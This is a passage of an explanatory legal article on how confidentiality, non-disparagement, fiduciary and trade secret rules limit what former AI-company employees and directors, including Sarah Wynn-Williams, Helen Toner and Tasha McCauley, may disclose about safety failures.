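California restricts both workplace rules and exit agreements. Labor Code section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting or enforcing rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. Section 232.5 bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about their working conditions. Neither section gives employees a general right to talk to the press about a product.

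The more useful provision for departing employees is section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, which the legislature expanded in a change that took effect in 2022. Under it, a separation agreement may not prohibit someone from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace, and any non-disparagement clause in the agreement must say so. The employer must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to consult one. OpenAI's seven calendar days are about as long.

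Section 12964.5 does not limit the audience, so it covers disclosures to a newspaper as well as to a regulator. Unlawful acts include harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct" that the person has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It is unclear whether deceiving the public about a safety test counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace", since the people deceived are elsewhere. Employers may still protect trade secrets that do not involve unlawful acts, and the section does not apply to the negotiated settlement of a claim that an employee has already filed.

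Congress has legislated on silence agreements only for sexual assault and harassment. The Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in such disputes if the person signed before the dispute arose. The Act does not help someone who signs a settlement after complaining, and it does not cover AI safety.

A 2023 labour board decision, *McLaren Macomb*, covers more subjects but fewer people. The National Labor Relations Board held that a Michigan hospital had broken federal labour law merely by offering 11 permanently furloughed workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board reasoned that such terms discourage people from exercising their right to discuss working conditions and help one another. A federal appeals court upheld the order in September 2024 on narrower grounds and took no position on the board's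 wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. The decision still appears to stand, because withdrawing guidance does not overrule it, but a board with different members could well abandon it.

Federal labour law excludes supervisors, managers and contractors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment in exercising authority over other staff, such as the power to hire or discipline them. Many senior safety researchers lead teams and would fall outside the decision's protection. Wynn-Williams's complaint, which also calls Meta's terms an unfair labour practice, says twice that she could not use "her own independent judgment" over hiring or budgets and had to seek approval. This wording is presumably meant to show that she was not a supervisor, which won't be easy because she was a global director.

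| Rule | Speech it protects | Who or what falls outside it | Does it cover the skipped test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Communication with SEC staff about possible securities violations | Every other audience | Only if the company may have misled investors |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Reports of suspected violations of law to government or inside the company | The press and outside evaluators | Yes, if skipping it or misreporting it broke a law |
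| California Government Code section 12964.5 | Information about unlawful acts in the workplace, to any audience | Negotiated settlements of filed claims | Uncertain |
| Speak Out Act | Statements about sexual assault or harassment | Agreements signed after the dispute arose | No |
| *McLaren Macomb* | Discussion of working conditions and labour disputes | Supervisors, managers and contractors | Only as far as it concerns staff's own working conditions |

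### How an arbitrator silenced Sarah Wynn-Williams

All these defences depend on someone ruling on the clause before it takes effect. Wynn-Williams's experience shows how long that can take when the contract requires arbitration, in which a person chosen under the contract decides the dispute privately instead of a judge.

Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its executives and its employees. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accuses Meta's leaders of sexual harassment, of courting the Chinese government and of targeting vulnerable teenage girls with advertising. Meta disputes the book and told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that it had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

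As the book came out, Meta applied to an emergency arbitrator, who can issue temporary orders within days, before the parties have appointed anyone to hear the full case. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. According to PPC Land's account of her complaint, Meta had sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reported that the publisher did attend and argued that it was not bound by an agreement it had never signed.

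The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. He prohibited the book's author from promoting it or criticising Meta, but he had no power over the publisher, so the book stayed on sale. The writers' organisation PEN America pointed out that the order applied whether or not her allegations were true. The clause has no exception for true statements, and Gowen did not have to decide whether anything in the book was false or whether public policy allowed her to say it.

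Meta would have had difficulty getting such an order from a court. American judges very rarely ban speech before a trial, because courts treat such a ban, known as a prior restraint, as the most serious kind of censorship under the First Amendment. Wynn-Williams's lawyers argue that Meta chose arbitration for that reason. But the First Amendment restrains the government, and an arbitrator is a private person applying a private contract. Her lawyers may have to persuade the court that an award backed by the threat of judicial enforcement amounts to government action, and many courts have rejected versions of that argument.

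The temporary order has lasted more than 20 months. The arbitrator hearing the full case has declined to lift or clarify it. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach of the agreement, Fortune (2026) reported, and in March 2026 Meta asked for a further $1,500 per violation as a sanction. Wynn-Williams says she has never mentioned Meta or the book at any public appearance, but that Meta treats almost any appearance as promotion.

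She sued in a California federal court on 25 June 2026. *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a statement from her law firm, Selendy Gay, says she asked the court to cancel the order, declare the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses unenforceable, and suspend the order while the case continues. The separate challenge to the arbitration clause is important because, under Supreme Court precedent, an arbitrator normally decides whether the contract as a whole is valid, but a court can hear a challenge to the arbitration clause itself.

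Both sides have since argued before the judge, but no decision has been reported. The order still applied when Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described it as still in force on 4 December. Meta calls the lawsuit a ploy to sell more books, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

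An AI safety researcher in the same position would have fewer arguments. Wynn-Williams relies partly on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment go to court despite an arbitration clause. The law doesn't apply without such an allegation, and a New York federal judge sent another former Meta employee's retaliation suit to arbitration for that reason, according to *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

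A researcher also can't count on a court to correct an arbitrator's mistakes. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, judges can set an award aside for reasons such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for getting the law wrong. California courts have occasionally gone further. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeals court threw out an award against a former employee of a trading firm because the confidentiality terms were so broad that they would have kept him out of his profession. California bans agreements that do this, whatever they are called. A confidentiality agreement that covers nearly everything a researcher knows about training models may be unenforceable for the same reason.

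### Do unenforceable clauses still deter people?

In March 2026 GAO reported that broad agreements can deter people from reporting wrongdoing even when no court would enforce them. Most of the specialists it interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage disclosure. Employees may not know that a clause is unenforceable and may have to pay a lawyer to find out. Some also feared the cost of a legal fight even if they would eventually win.

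The evidence behind this finding is thin. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers, all of which it selected using its own judgment. It did not survey employees or compare reporting rates under broad and narrow agreements, so the report cannot show how many disclosures such clauses prevent. Several of the organisations work with people already in trouble, and may see fewer people who ignored a clause and faced no consequences.

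Still, the mechanism is plausible and fits what people have said about their own decisions. Wynn-Williams describes rehearsing sentences before saying them and worrying about which word will bring the next legal letter, though she is under an order, which is a much stronger deterrent than an untested clause. Hilton's view of OpenAI's agreements was much like the view GAO's specialists take of broad agreements in general.

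If the specialists are right, court decisions that void clauses one at a time will not help most people, because they never go to court. Agencies have tried to deal with the wording of agreements instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, will not approve a settlement unless the employee remains free to report to the government. The FTC has no such programme and no power to protect its informants from retaliation, although it is the agency to which an employee would most naturally report the skipped test.

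### The employers' reply

Employers answer that people agree to these clauses voluntarily and are paid for it. Meta can say that Wynn-Williams took $780,000 and then broke the agreement. A dispute between a company and a senior employee is often expensive and embarrassing for both, and a company will pay more for a settlement that also ends the public argument. Some employees also want confidentiality, particularly if the company has made accusations against them. A law that voided every such clause would probably lower settlement offers and send more cases to trial. California's exemption for negotiated settlements reflects that concern.

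Courts take seriously the concern that refusing to enforce these clauses would discourage settlements, but they have not treated it as decisive. In *EEOC v. Astra* (1996), a drug company had settled sexual harassment complaints on terms that barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency investigating it. The company argued that nobody would settle without such terms. The appeals court weighed that concern against the agency's need for information and blocked the company from enforcing the ban on communicating with the agency.

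The employers' argument is most convincing when both sides had lawyers and negotiated over a dispute that mainly concerned them. It has some force for Anthropic's former severance terms, which offered new money for silence, but hardly any for OpenAI's release, which offered none. If a model is dangerous, the people at risk had no part in the agreement and received none of the money, so even if the person who signed was paid generously and was content with the deal, that does not settle whether a court should enforce it.

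### Defamation applies without any contract

Someone who never signed anything can still be sued for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of a person or company. The main difference from a non-disparagement clause is that truth is a complete defence to defamation. Meta called the allegations in *Careless People* "false and defamatory", but according to Wynn-Williams's complaint it never brought a defamation claim. Under the contract, Meta had to show only that she had criticised the company, whereas a company suing for defamation over matters of public concern generally has to prove that the statements were false.

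A company or executive that counts as a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The best-known AI developers and their chief executives would probably qualify as public figures. A mid-level manager whom the researcher blames for cancelling the test might not, and could then win by proving carelessness instead of actual malice, so the researcher has good reason to describe the decision without naming the manager.

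Opinions are safe only if they do not imply false facts. "The company is reckless" is an opinion when the speaker sets out the public record behind it. If a former safety researcher says the same thing without giving reasons, listeners may infer inside knowledge of something specific. "Nobody ran the test" is a statement of fact, and it would be false if another team had run the test without telling the researcher. "I was responsible for the test and did not run it, and I know of nobody who did" is safer because it is limited to what the speaker knows.

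Proving the truth can be hard for a researcher who has properly left all the documents behind. The researcher may have to wait until each side in the lawsuit must hand over evidence, and legal bills will have built up by then. California reduces this risk with a statute against suits meant to silence public debate. It lets a defendant ask the court to dismiss a weak claim early and recover legal fees if the request succeeds. A 2023 state law gives stronger protection to people who report sexual harassment, but it does not cover people who report AI safety failures. Those it covers can recover legal fees and possibly triple damages after a retaliatory defamation suit, according to Particle.news' *Judge Denies Blake Lively's Bid for More Filings in Fees Fight*.

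Protection against defamation claims also depends on the audience. California gives reports to government agencies a broad privilege, except for police reports that the speaker knows to be false, but it does not extend this privilege to social media posts. American rules may not apply abroad. In England the defendant has to prove that a statement was true, so a former employee of a London AI office could find the same statement harder to defend there.

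## What may a former director reveal?

A director who never signed a confidentiality agreement still has to keep the board's secrets. In the United States this duty comes from the law of the state where the organisation is incorporated, which is Delaware for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, was a Delaware corporation, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explained in an article on the dismissal. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into two Delaware entities, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a business that the foundation controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose written into its charter.

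### Confidentiality as part of loyalty

Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. According to JD Supra's *Practical Tips on Board Confidentiality*, confidentiality falls under the duty of loyalty, although its exact scope is unclear. A Delaware company can excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a director who leaks risks personal liability.

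There is surprisingly little legal authority for the duty of confidentiality. Moscow's *Director Confidentiality* found limited support for a blanket rule and argued for exceptions, since many disclosures either do not harm the company or have its express or implied consent. Most of the court decisions involve directors who passed information to an investor or a competitor, and they do not easily extend to a director who wants to warn the public.

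One Delaware judge did consider a director who claimed to be acting for better governance. Simon Michael sat on the board of a start-up that was running out of cash, and he thought its chief executive had too much control. To win another board seat for his group of investors, he urged the company's last potential funder to hold back and revealed that the company had no one else to turn to for money. Noble (2012), in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, ruled that this was disloyal, and added that even the best intentions would have been hard to reconcile with the harm Michael risked causing. But the judge also wrote that a majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" merely because it dislikes what she says. A dissident could challenge the majority's decisions and share her concerns with other shareholders, but generally could not release confidential information to do so. The company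 proved no damages and had to pay its own lawyers.

The court vacated this decision in May 2015, according to an update to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012). The decision is therefore not precedent, though its reasoning may still be a fair guide to how a Delaware judge would approach the problem. Suppose a director learns at a board meeting that the company skipped a promised safety test. Saying "I think the board was wrong to allow this release" expresses dissent, but saying "The head of testing told us in March that nobody had run the test" reveals confidential information.

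### What survives resignation

Resignation ends most of a director's duties. Jenner & Block's *Fiduciary Duties of Former Directors of Delaware Corporations* describes exceptions for transactions that began before the director left or that were "founded on information acquired during the fiduciary relationship". In *BelCom v. Robb* (1998), a former director had claimed millions of dollars in frivolous expenses and then harassed the company to make it pay. Two cases from 2020 involved former directors who used confidential knowledge, one to harm the company and the other to compete for a city contract.

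These were all commercial disputes, and none settles whether a former director who warns the public without pay has misused what they learned on the board. The phrase about information is broad enough to cover such a warning, but a court could confine it to business dealings.

Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is more explicit. It bars an agent from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party, even after the relationship ends. Under an exception in the official comment, an agent may tell law enforcement that the principal is committing or about to commit a crime, and may also warn a private party whom the illegal conduct is harming or will harm. Directors are not technically agents, because they act collectively as a board, so a court would have to apply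 the section by analogy. A former director with evidence that the company defrauded its customers about the safety test could cite this exception to defend a report to a prosecutor. The exception would help much less if the company had merely dropped a test that it had never promised anyone, however dangerous that was.

In the UK, where Google DeepMind is based, section 170(2) of the Companies Act 2006 keeps two duties in force after a director leaves. A former director must still avoid conflicts of interest when exploiting any property, information or opportunity they became aware of while in office. They also must not accept benefits from third parties in connection with things they did as a director. The word "exploiting" suggests gain, so a paid memoir looks riskier than an unpaid interview.

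A former director in the UK also owes a duty of confidence that does not depend on the Companies Act. English courts allow a public interest defence to it. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two technicians took internal documents when they left a company that made breath-testing machines. The documents cast doubt on the machines' accuracy, and the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish them because inaccurate readings could lead to drivers being wrongly convicted. The case could help someone who reveals a failed safety test, but the technicians weren't directors, and in other cases the courts have thought the information should go to the police or a regulator instead of the press.

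### Does loyalty to the mission permit disclosure?

OpenAI states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A former director might argue that humanity needs to know when a chief executive has misled the board, so telling the public is an act of loyalty. Scovell (2006), in *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, a paper on nonprofit boards, considers a more careful version based on the duty of obedience. Some commentators recognise this duty, which requires directors to further the organisation's mission and ensure that it obeys the law. A dissenting director might invoke it when a decision is so fundamental that it calls the charitable purpose into question.

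Delaware law gives the argument some support. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. OpenAI had also told investors that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. But as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out, the court in *Oberly* also judged the conduct of nonprofit directors by standards developed for ordinary companies. The firm doubts that OpenAI's directors could pursue the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of investors and employees. That seems too sceptical, given that OpenAI had warned its investors in writing.

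But even if the mission comes first, that does not entitle each director to decide alone how to serve it. Scovell notes that a board member acts for the organisation only through a properly constituted meeting or an express delegation. A former director can no longer do what a serving director can, such as demand records, ask for independent legal advice, have a dissent recorded in the minutes and vote to dismiss the chief executive. Nor can a former director vote with a majority to publish the company's own secrets, which the board may do because the secrecy exists for the organisation's benefit and the board decides what benefits it.

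Timing therefore matters. The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of the six-member board, and for a few days they could probably have authorised a detailed public account, subject to defamation law and any promises they had made to staff. Instead, they published a short statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Once Toner and McCauley left the board, they could no longer authorise OpenAI to release anything.

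A company's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't change this. Delaware's statute requires directors of such companies to weigh the public purpose, but it also provides that they owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in that purpose. Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation on terms that require directors of the business to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. A director could cite that rule to argue for delaying a release until someone had run the missing test, but it would be a weak defence for giving the board's papers to a newspaper after losing the vote.

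### Reporting to a state attorney general

In most American states, only a charity's directors and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue it for abandoning its purpose. Scovell infers that exceptions to confidentiality should permit disclosure only to the attorney general and other regulators, because they already have legal authority to act for the public.

The American Law Institute was then drafting principles for nonprofits that contained such an exception. A board member could in good faith give confidential information to an attorney general, another regulator or a court if they reasonably believed this appropriate "to prevent, mitigate or remedy harm to the charity". The draft was not law, and the exception covered only harm to the charity. Releasing an untested model may endanger the public without obviously harming the charity, though harm to the charity is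 easier to show if it exists to keep AI safe. The drafters said only that no definitive approach to talking to the press was possible and that a director should usually consult an independent lawyer. Scovell thought even this guidance too permissive.

Former OpenAI directors can approach the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both reviewed the 2025 reorganisation. A confidential letter to either, limited to what the office needs, is probably the safest voluntary disclosure a former OpenAI director can make outside the organisation. It still carries risk, because most whistleblower laws protect employees and give directors only patchy cover. The public may also see little result. Scovell notes that charity regulators have limited enforcement budgets, and an attorney general can investigate for years without publishing anything.

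The same letter would be less effective if it were about Anthropic. Anthropic is not a charity and no charity controls it, so an attorney general would have to rely on other powers, such as consumer protection law.

Courts can also compel a former director to speak. A duty of confidentiality generally does not excuse someone from complying with a subpoena, and former OpenAI directors have since given evidence in litigation.

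### Who controls the board's legal advice

Directors often see legal advice, and many assume they can do what they like with advice they requested. Laster (2023) explains the Delaware rule in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III v. FairXchange*. Ira Weiss, a director of a futures exchange, wanted it to look for other buyers before accepting an offer from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The other two directors began excluding him from discussions and arranged for a group of shareholders to remove him. When investment funds he managed later went to court over the value of their shares, the exchange tried to withhold legal advice from his time on the board.

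The judge ordered the company to hand it over. Directors and their company are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the company cannot claim that advice given during a director's tenure was confidential from that director. The company can avoid this by agreement, by openly forming a committee that excludes the director, or by warning the director that their interests now conflict with the company's. Weiss had no claim to advice given after his removal.

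A joint client's right to see the advice does not include a right to publish it. Laster adds that directors share information at their own risk and can be liable if their purpose is improper. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that when new managers take control of a company, the power to waive its privilege passes to them from the old managers. So OpenAI's present board decides whether the public may read the advice that its predecessors received about dismissing Altman. Toner has said that before the dismissal the directors could tell almost nobody outside their legal team, so much of the written record may well be privileged.

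A breach can also prevent the advice from being used as intended. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, by Richter, de Wied and colleagues, describes a 2024 Delaware case, *Icahn Partners v. deSouza*, in which a director of the gene-sequencing company Illumina had passed privileged material to investment funds linked to his employer. The funds used it to draft a complaint against other directors. The court struck the material from the complaint, according to the law firm Morris James.

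Privilege does not protect underlying facts, so a chief executive's false statement to the board does not become privileged when a director later describes it to a lawyer. The statement may still be confidential, but a court can order a witness to repeat it.

### What Toner and McCauley said, and when

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She and Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur, were among the four directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within days, and both women left the board.

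By Toner's account, an OpenAI lawyer told her during those days that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Toner answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission. She later called the lawyer's warning an intimidation tactic in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, as *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reported.

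The lawyer's claim, if Toner reported it accurately, was far too strong. Directors must consider in good faith whether a decision will destroy the organisation, and a court might fault a board that never did. But a director has no general duty to resign because employees and investors are furious. A company lawyer represents the company rather than its individual directors, so a director who hears such a claim needs her own lawyer before acting on it. Toner's answer was stronger than many people thought at the time, because she owed her duty to a nonprofit that existed for a purpose other than its own survival.

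In the December 2023 interview, Toner said that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, and declined to discuss the specific events behind it. Three months later, when the review of the dismissal ended, she and McCauley issued a joint statement. As quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." Readers could guess whom they meant, but the statement contained no facts that anyone could check.

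The two said much more in late May 2024. In the Economist, they argued from their experience at OpenAI that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Two days later, the TED AI Show podcast released an interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases, outright lying to the board". The transcript in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* contains four examples.

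| Toner's example | Already public | New in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter | The launch in November 2022 | Nobody had told the board in advance |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | His ownership, which the press had reported in February 2024 | The board had not known |
| Altman gave inaccurate information about formal safety processes on multiple occasions | The board's statement that he was not consistently candid | Safety processes were among the subjects |
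| Altman lied to other directors to push Toner off the board after she published a research paper | Wide press coverage | Toner's own account of it |

Toner introduced the list by saying "I can't share all the examples", and said that she could discuss the last one because it had been so widely reported. She did not explain why she couldn't share the rest. The reason could have been fiduciary duty, an agreement made on leaving, privilege, a promise to a colleague or caution. She seems to have chosen her examples carefully. She produced no documents, described no technical work and repeated no legal advice, and most of the new information was about things the board had not been told.

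The third example is the most important for AI safety and the least specific. Toner did not say which safety process she meant, what Altman said about it or what was true, so listeners could not check the accusation and Altman could not easily rebut it. The interview's most sensitive disclosure was probably that two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with complaints about Altman, supported by documents and screenshots. Toner did not name them, but colleagues might have been able to identify them. She acknowledged that the two had since tried to play down what they said.

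OpenAI does not appear to have sued either woman, but this is not evidence that everything they said was lawful. A suit would have let their lawyers demand documents about whether Altman misled the board, and OpenAI might have struggled to prove any damages, as the company did in the *Shocking* case. OpenAI could also have consented to some disclosures or reached unpublished terms with the departing directors.

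### The WilmerHale review and Bret Taylor's reply

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. It has not published the report itself, so outsiders have only the company's account of what the firm found.

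According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. WilmerHale found that worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure had not prompted the dismissal, and neither had the company's finances, the speed of its research, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also told reporters the review found the directors had acted in good faith.

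In a response to Toner's interview, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Taylor said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated the review's finding that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. He did not deny any of the four examples. In a reply in the Economist, he and Larry Summers, another director, rejected the two women's claims and said they had found Altman forthcoming. Their experience is relevant to Altman's character, but they joined the board only after the events in dispute.

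The published findings conflict less with Toner's account than either side's tone suggests. A board can dismiss someone because it no longer believes what he says, including what he says about safety processes. Toner had said in December that the dismissal was not about AI safety. WilmerHale concluded that the board's original statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, and one of those reasons was that Altman had not been consistently candid. That conclusion confirms what the directors believed, though not that they were right. However, the finding that nothing required Altman's removal counts against the view that the directors had no choice.

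The public still cannot tell whether Altman gave the board false information about safety or, if he did, how serious it was. Some of the other evidence can be read in more than one way. Commenters on the transcript pointed out that OpenAI regarded ChatGPT internally as a low-key research preview, and that the underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022. It would help to know what management normally reported to the board, but only the minutes or people who attended the meetings can show that.

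### Board candour against the public's need to know

Scovell's main argument for secrecy is that directors can supervise managers only if managers tell them the truth. Managers who fear leaks may confide only in the board's most loyal members. She also warns that dissenting directors are sometimes wrong, and gives the example of one who leaks an internal audit without mentioning that the organisation is already fixing the problems.

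Her strongest example on the other side is based on the scandal at United Way, an American charity. A minority of directors repeatedly asked for an investigation into the chief executive's conduct. The majority resisted, and colleagues declined to re-elect those who had asked. The board acted only after newspapers revealed that management had withheld a report confirming some of the allegations. The executive was later convicted over the misuse of $1.5 million.

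At OpenAI, the candour argument for secrecy is strongest for the two executives who complained to the board in October 2023, because without secrecy the next ones may stay silent. It is much weaker for a chief executive accused of misleading the board. If Toner is right, confidentiality did not make Altman candid, and afterwards it made his lack of candour harder to expose. The reasonable compromise is for former directors to describe what management told the board, or failed to tell it, while leaving out colleagues' confidences, privileged advice and technical detail, though the law does not clearly permit even this much. Toner kept fairly close to that compromise, apart from mentioning the two executives.

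A more orderly way to speak is to resign in protest. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) argues that an outspoken resignation can alert investors to misconduct they could not otherwise see, and so put pressure on the company to change. American public companies must report when a director resigns over a disagreement, known to an executive officer, about operations, policies or practices. Yet of 3,825 resignations from S&P 500 boards between 2016 and 2024, only four came with a disclosed disagreement, according to a count from this research relayed by the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. Most directors presumably leave for ordinary reasons, so the count doesn't show how many disputes went unreported. But the full article, *The Sound of Silence* (2024), examines several departures where the company's filing mentioned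 no disagreement despite strong evidence of one.

Tom Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard in May 2006 over the methods its chairman was using to find out who had leaked board discussions to the press. The company announced his departure without giving the reason. Perkins spent the summer asking the company to correct its filing, and when it refused, his lawyer notified regulators. In September the company disclosed in a new filing that investigators had obtained phone records under false pretences. Scovell, who recounts the episode, suggests that nonprofits should perhaps have to explain such resignations in their tax filings too.

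In 2023 OpenAI was a private company controlled by a nonprofit, so the rule did not apply to Toner and McCauley. It does apply to Meta and to Google's parent, Alphabet, because the shares of both are publicly traded. If a director of either resigned because the company had skipped a promised safety test, the company would have four business days to describe the disagreement in a public filing. It would also have to let the director respond by letter and file that letter. A director who wants to use this rule should put the objection in writing to an executive before leaving, and should not agree to say that the resignation was for personal reasons.

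## When does trade secret law allow disclosure?

Trade secret law protects only information that meets a legal definition, and information about many governance failures probably doesn't. When information does qualify, American law lets people disclose it to an official or a lawyer under strict conditions. The European Union permits a wider range of disclosures, and the United Kingdom leaves most of the question to judges.

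### Applying the definition to five items

In American law, section 1839 of the federal criminal code, *Definitions* (2021), requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have "independent economic value" because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the definition referred to what "the public" did not know. Congress replaced "the public" with people who could gain economically from the information, so the public's interest in a fact does not make it a trade secret.

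| Item | Trade secret? | The company's best argument | The best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Clearly, unless published | A rival could run the model without paying to train it | None, if the company guards them |
| Training method | Clearly, if unpublished | A rival could copy it and save the cost of research | Parts of it are public knowledge or general skill |
| Unpublished safety test result | Arguable | It shows rivals what the model can do, or which safeguards fail | A bare pass or fail teaches a rival little |
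| Minutes showing that a test was skipped | Parts may be, but probably not the omission | The minutes also record product plans | A competitor cannot use the omission to build anything |
| Executive's false statement to staff | Very unlikely | Only staff who had promised secrecy heard it | A false assurance contains no valuable knowledge |

A training method can be a trade secret even if every step appears in a published paper. Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, explains that a secret combination of known elements can meet the EU's definition, and American courts take a similar view. Employees who take no files when they leave can still reveal trade secrets, because memorised facts can qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states.

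The test result is the hardest item to classify. A score sheet showing which attacks got past which safeguards could save a competitor a lot of work. The statement "the model failed its biological weapons test" reveals much less, though a rival might still learn from it that a particular way of making models safe does not work, which can be valuable to know. The company's trade secret claim is stronger when a result reveals more about the engineering.

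A court would probably resist treating the minutes and the false statement as trade secrets. The company might argue that a rival could use the news to win customers, or that investors could bet against its shares, but that reasoning would make every scandal at a listed company a trade secret. The disclosure harms the company by making people think less of it, without giving anyone know-how.

The EU's definition is slightly better for companies. Under recital 14 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests". Embarrassing minutes could meet that test. However, the recital also requires a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and it is hard to see one in concealing a lie to staff.

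Anyone who receives a trade secret, such as an evaluator or a newspaper, can also be liable for passing it on if they had reason to know that their source owed the company a duty of secrecy.

### The American immunity, element by element

The immunity from civil and criminal trade secret liability in section 1833(b) (United States Code, *Economic espionage*) covers any "individual", so a former director or contractor can use it as well as an employee.

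The disclosure must be "in confidence", a term the section does not define. A letter marked confidential and addressed to a named official should qualify. A comment on an agency's public website or an email copied to a reporter would not. Asking for confidential treatment in writing is sensible, since American agencies have to release many of their records on request.

The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or a lawyer. A researcher in San Francisco who sends trade secrets to the European Commission gets no immunity from this section, because the Commission is not an American authority, and neither does one who sends them to an outside evaluator. Before 2016, the law exempted reports to a government body only if it had authority over the violation. Congress dropped that condition, so someone who writes to the wrong agency is still protected. The disclosure can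 reach the official "indirectly", which presumably allows an intermediary if everyone involved keeps the information confidential. The lawyer need not be the person's own, but using one's own adds the protection of privilege.

The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" the violation. A researcher who dislikes the chief executive probably still qualifies if the purpose of the disclosure is to report a suspected fraud. Giving a confidential file to a lawyer as leverage in severance talks probably would not qualify. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an early case on the immunity, an employee of an insurance company had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer's suit because it could not yet tell whether he met the conditions. Someone who qualifies for the immunity may therefore still have to defend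 a lawsuit.

Finally, there must be a "suspected violation of law". The person does not have to be right about the violation, and the section is not limited to particular laws. If the company told customers it had run a safety test when it had not, the researcher can point to the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

A warning about a danger that breaks no law does not meet this last condition. LawAI imagines a model that gives extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons, once they do a little work to get around its safeguards. If the company can release the model legally, an employee who sends the test data to the government has no violation to report, and so has no immunity for disclosing any trade secrets in the data. The employee might avoid this problem if the company has made a false public statement about the model's safety, but not if it has said nothing.

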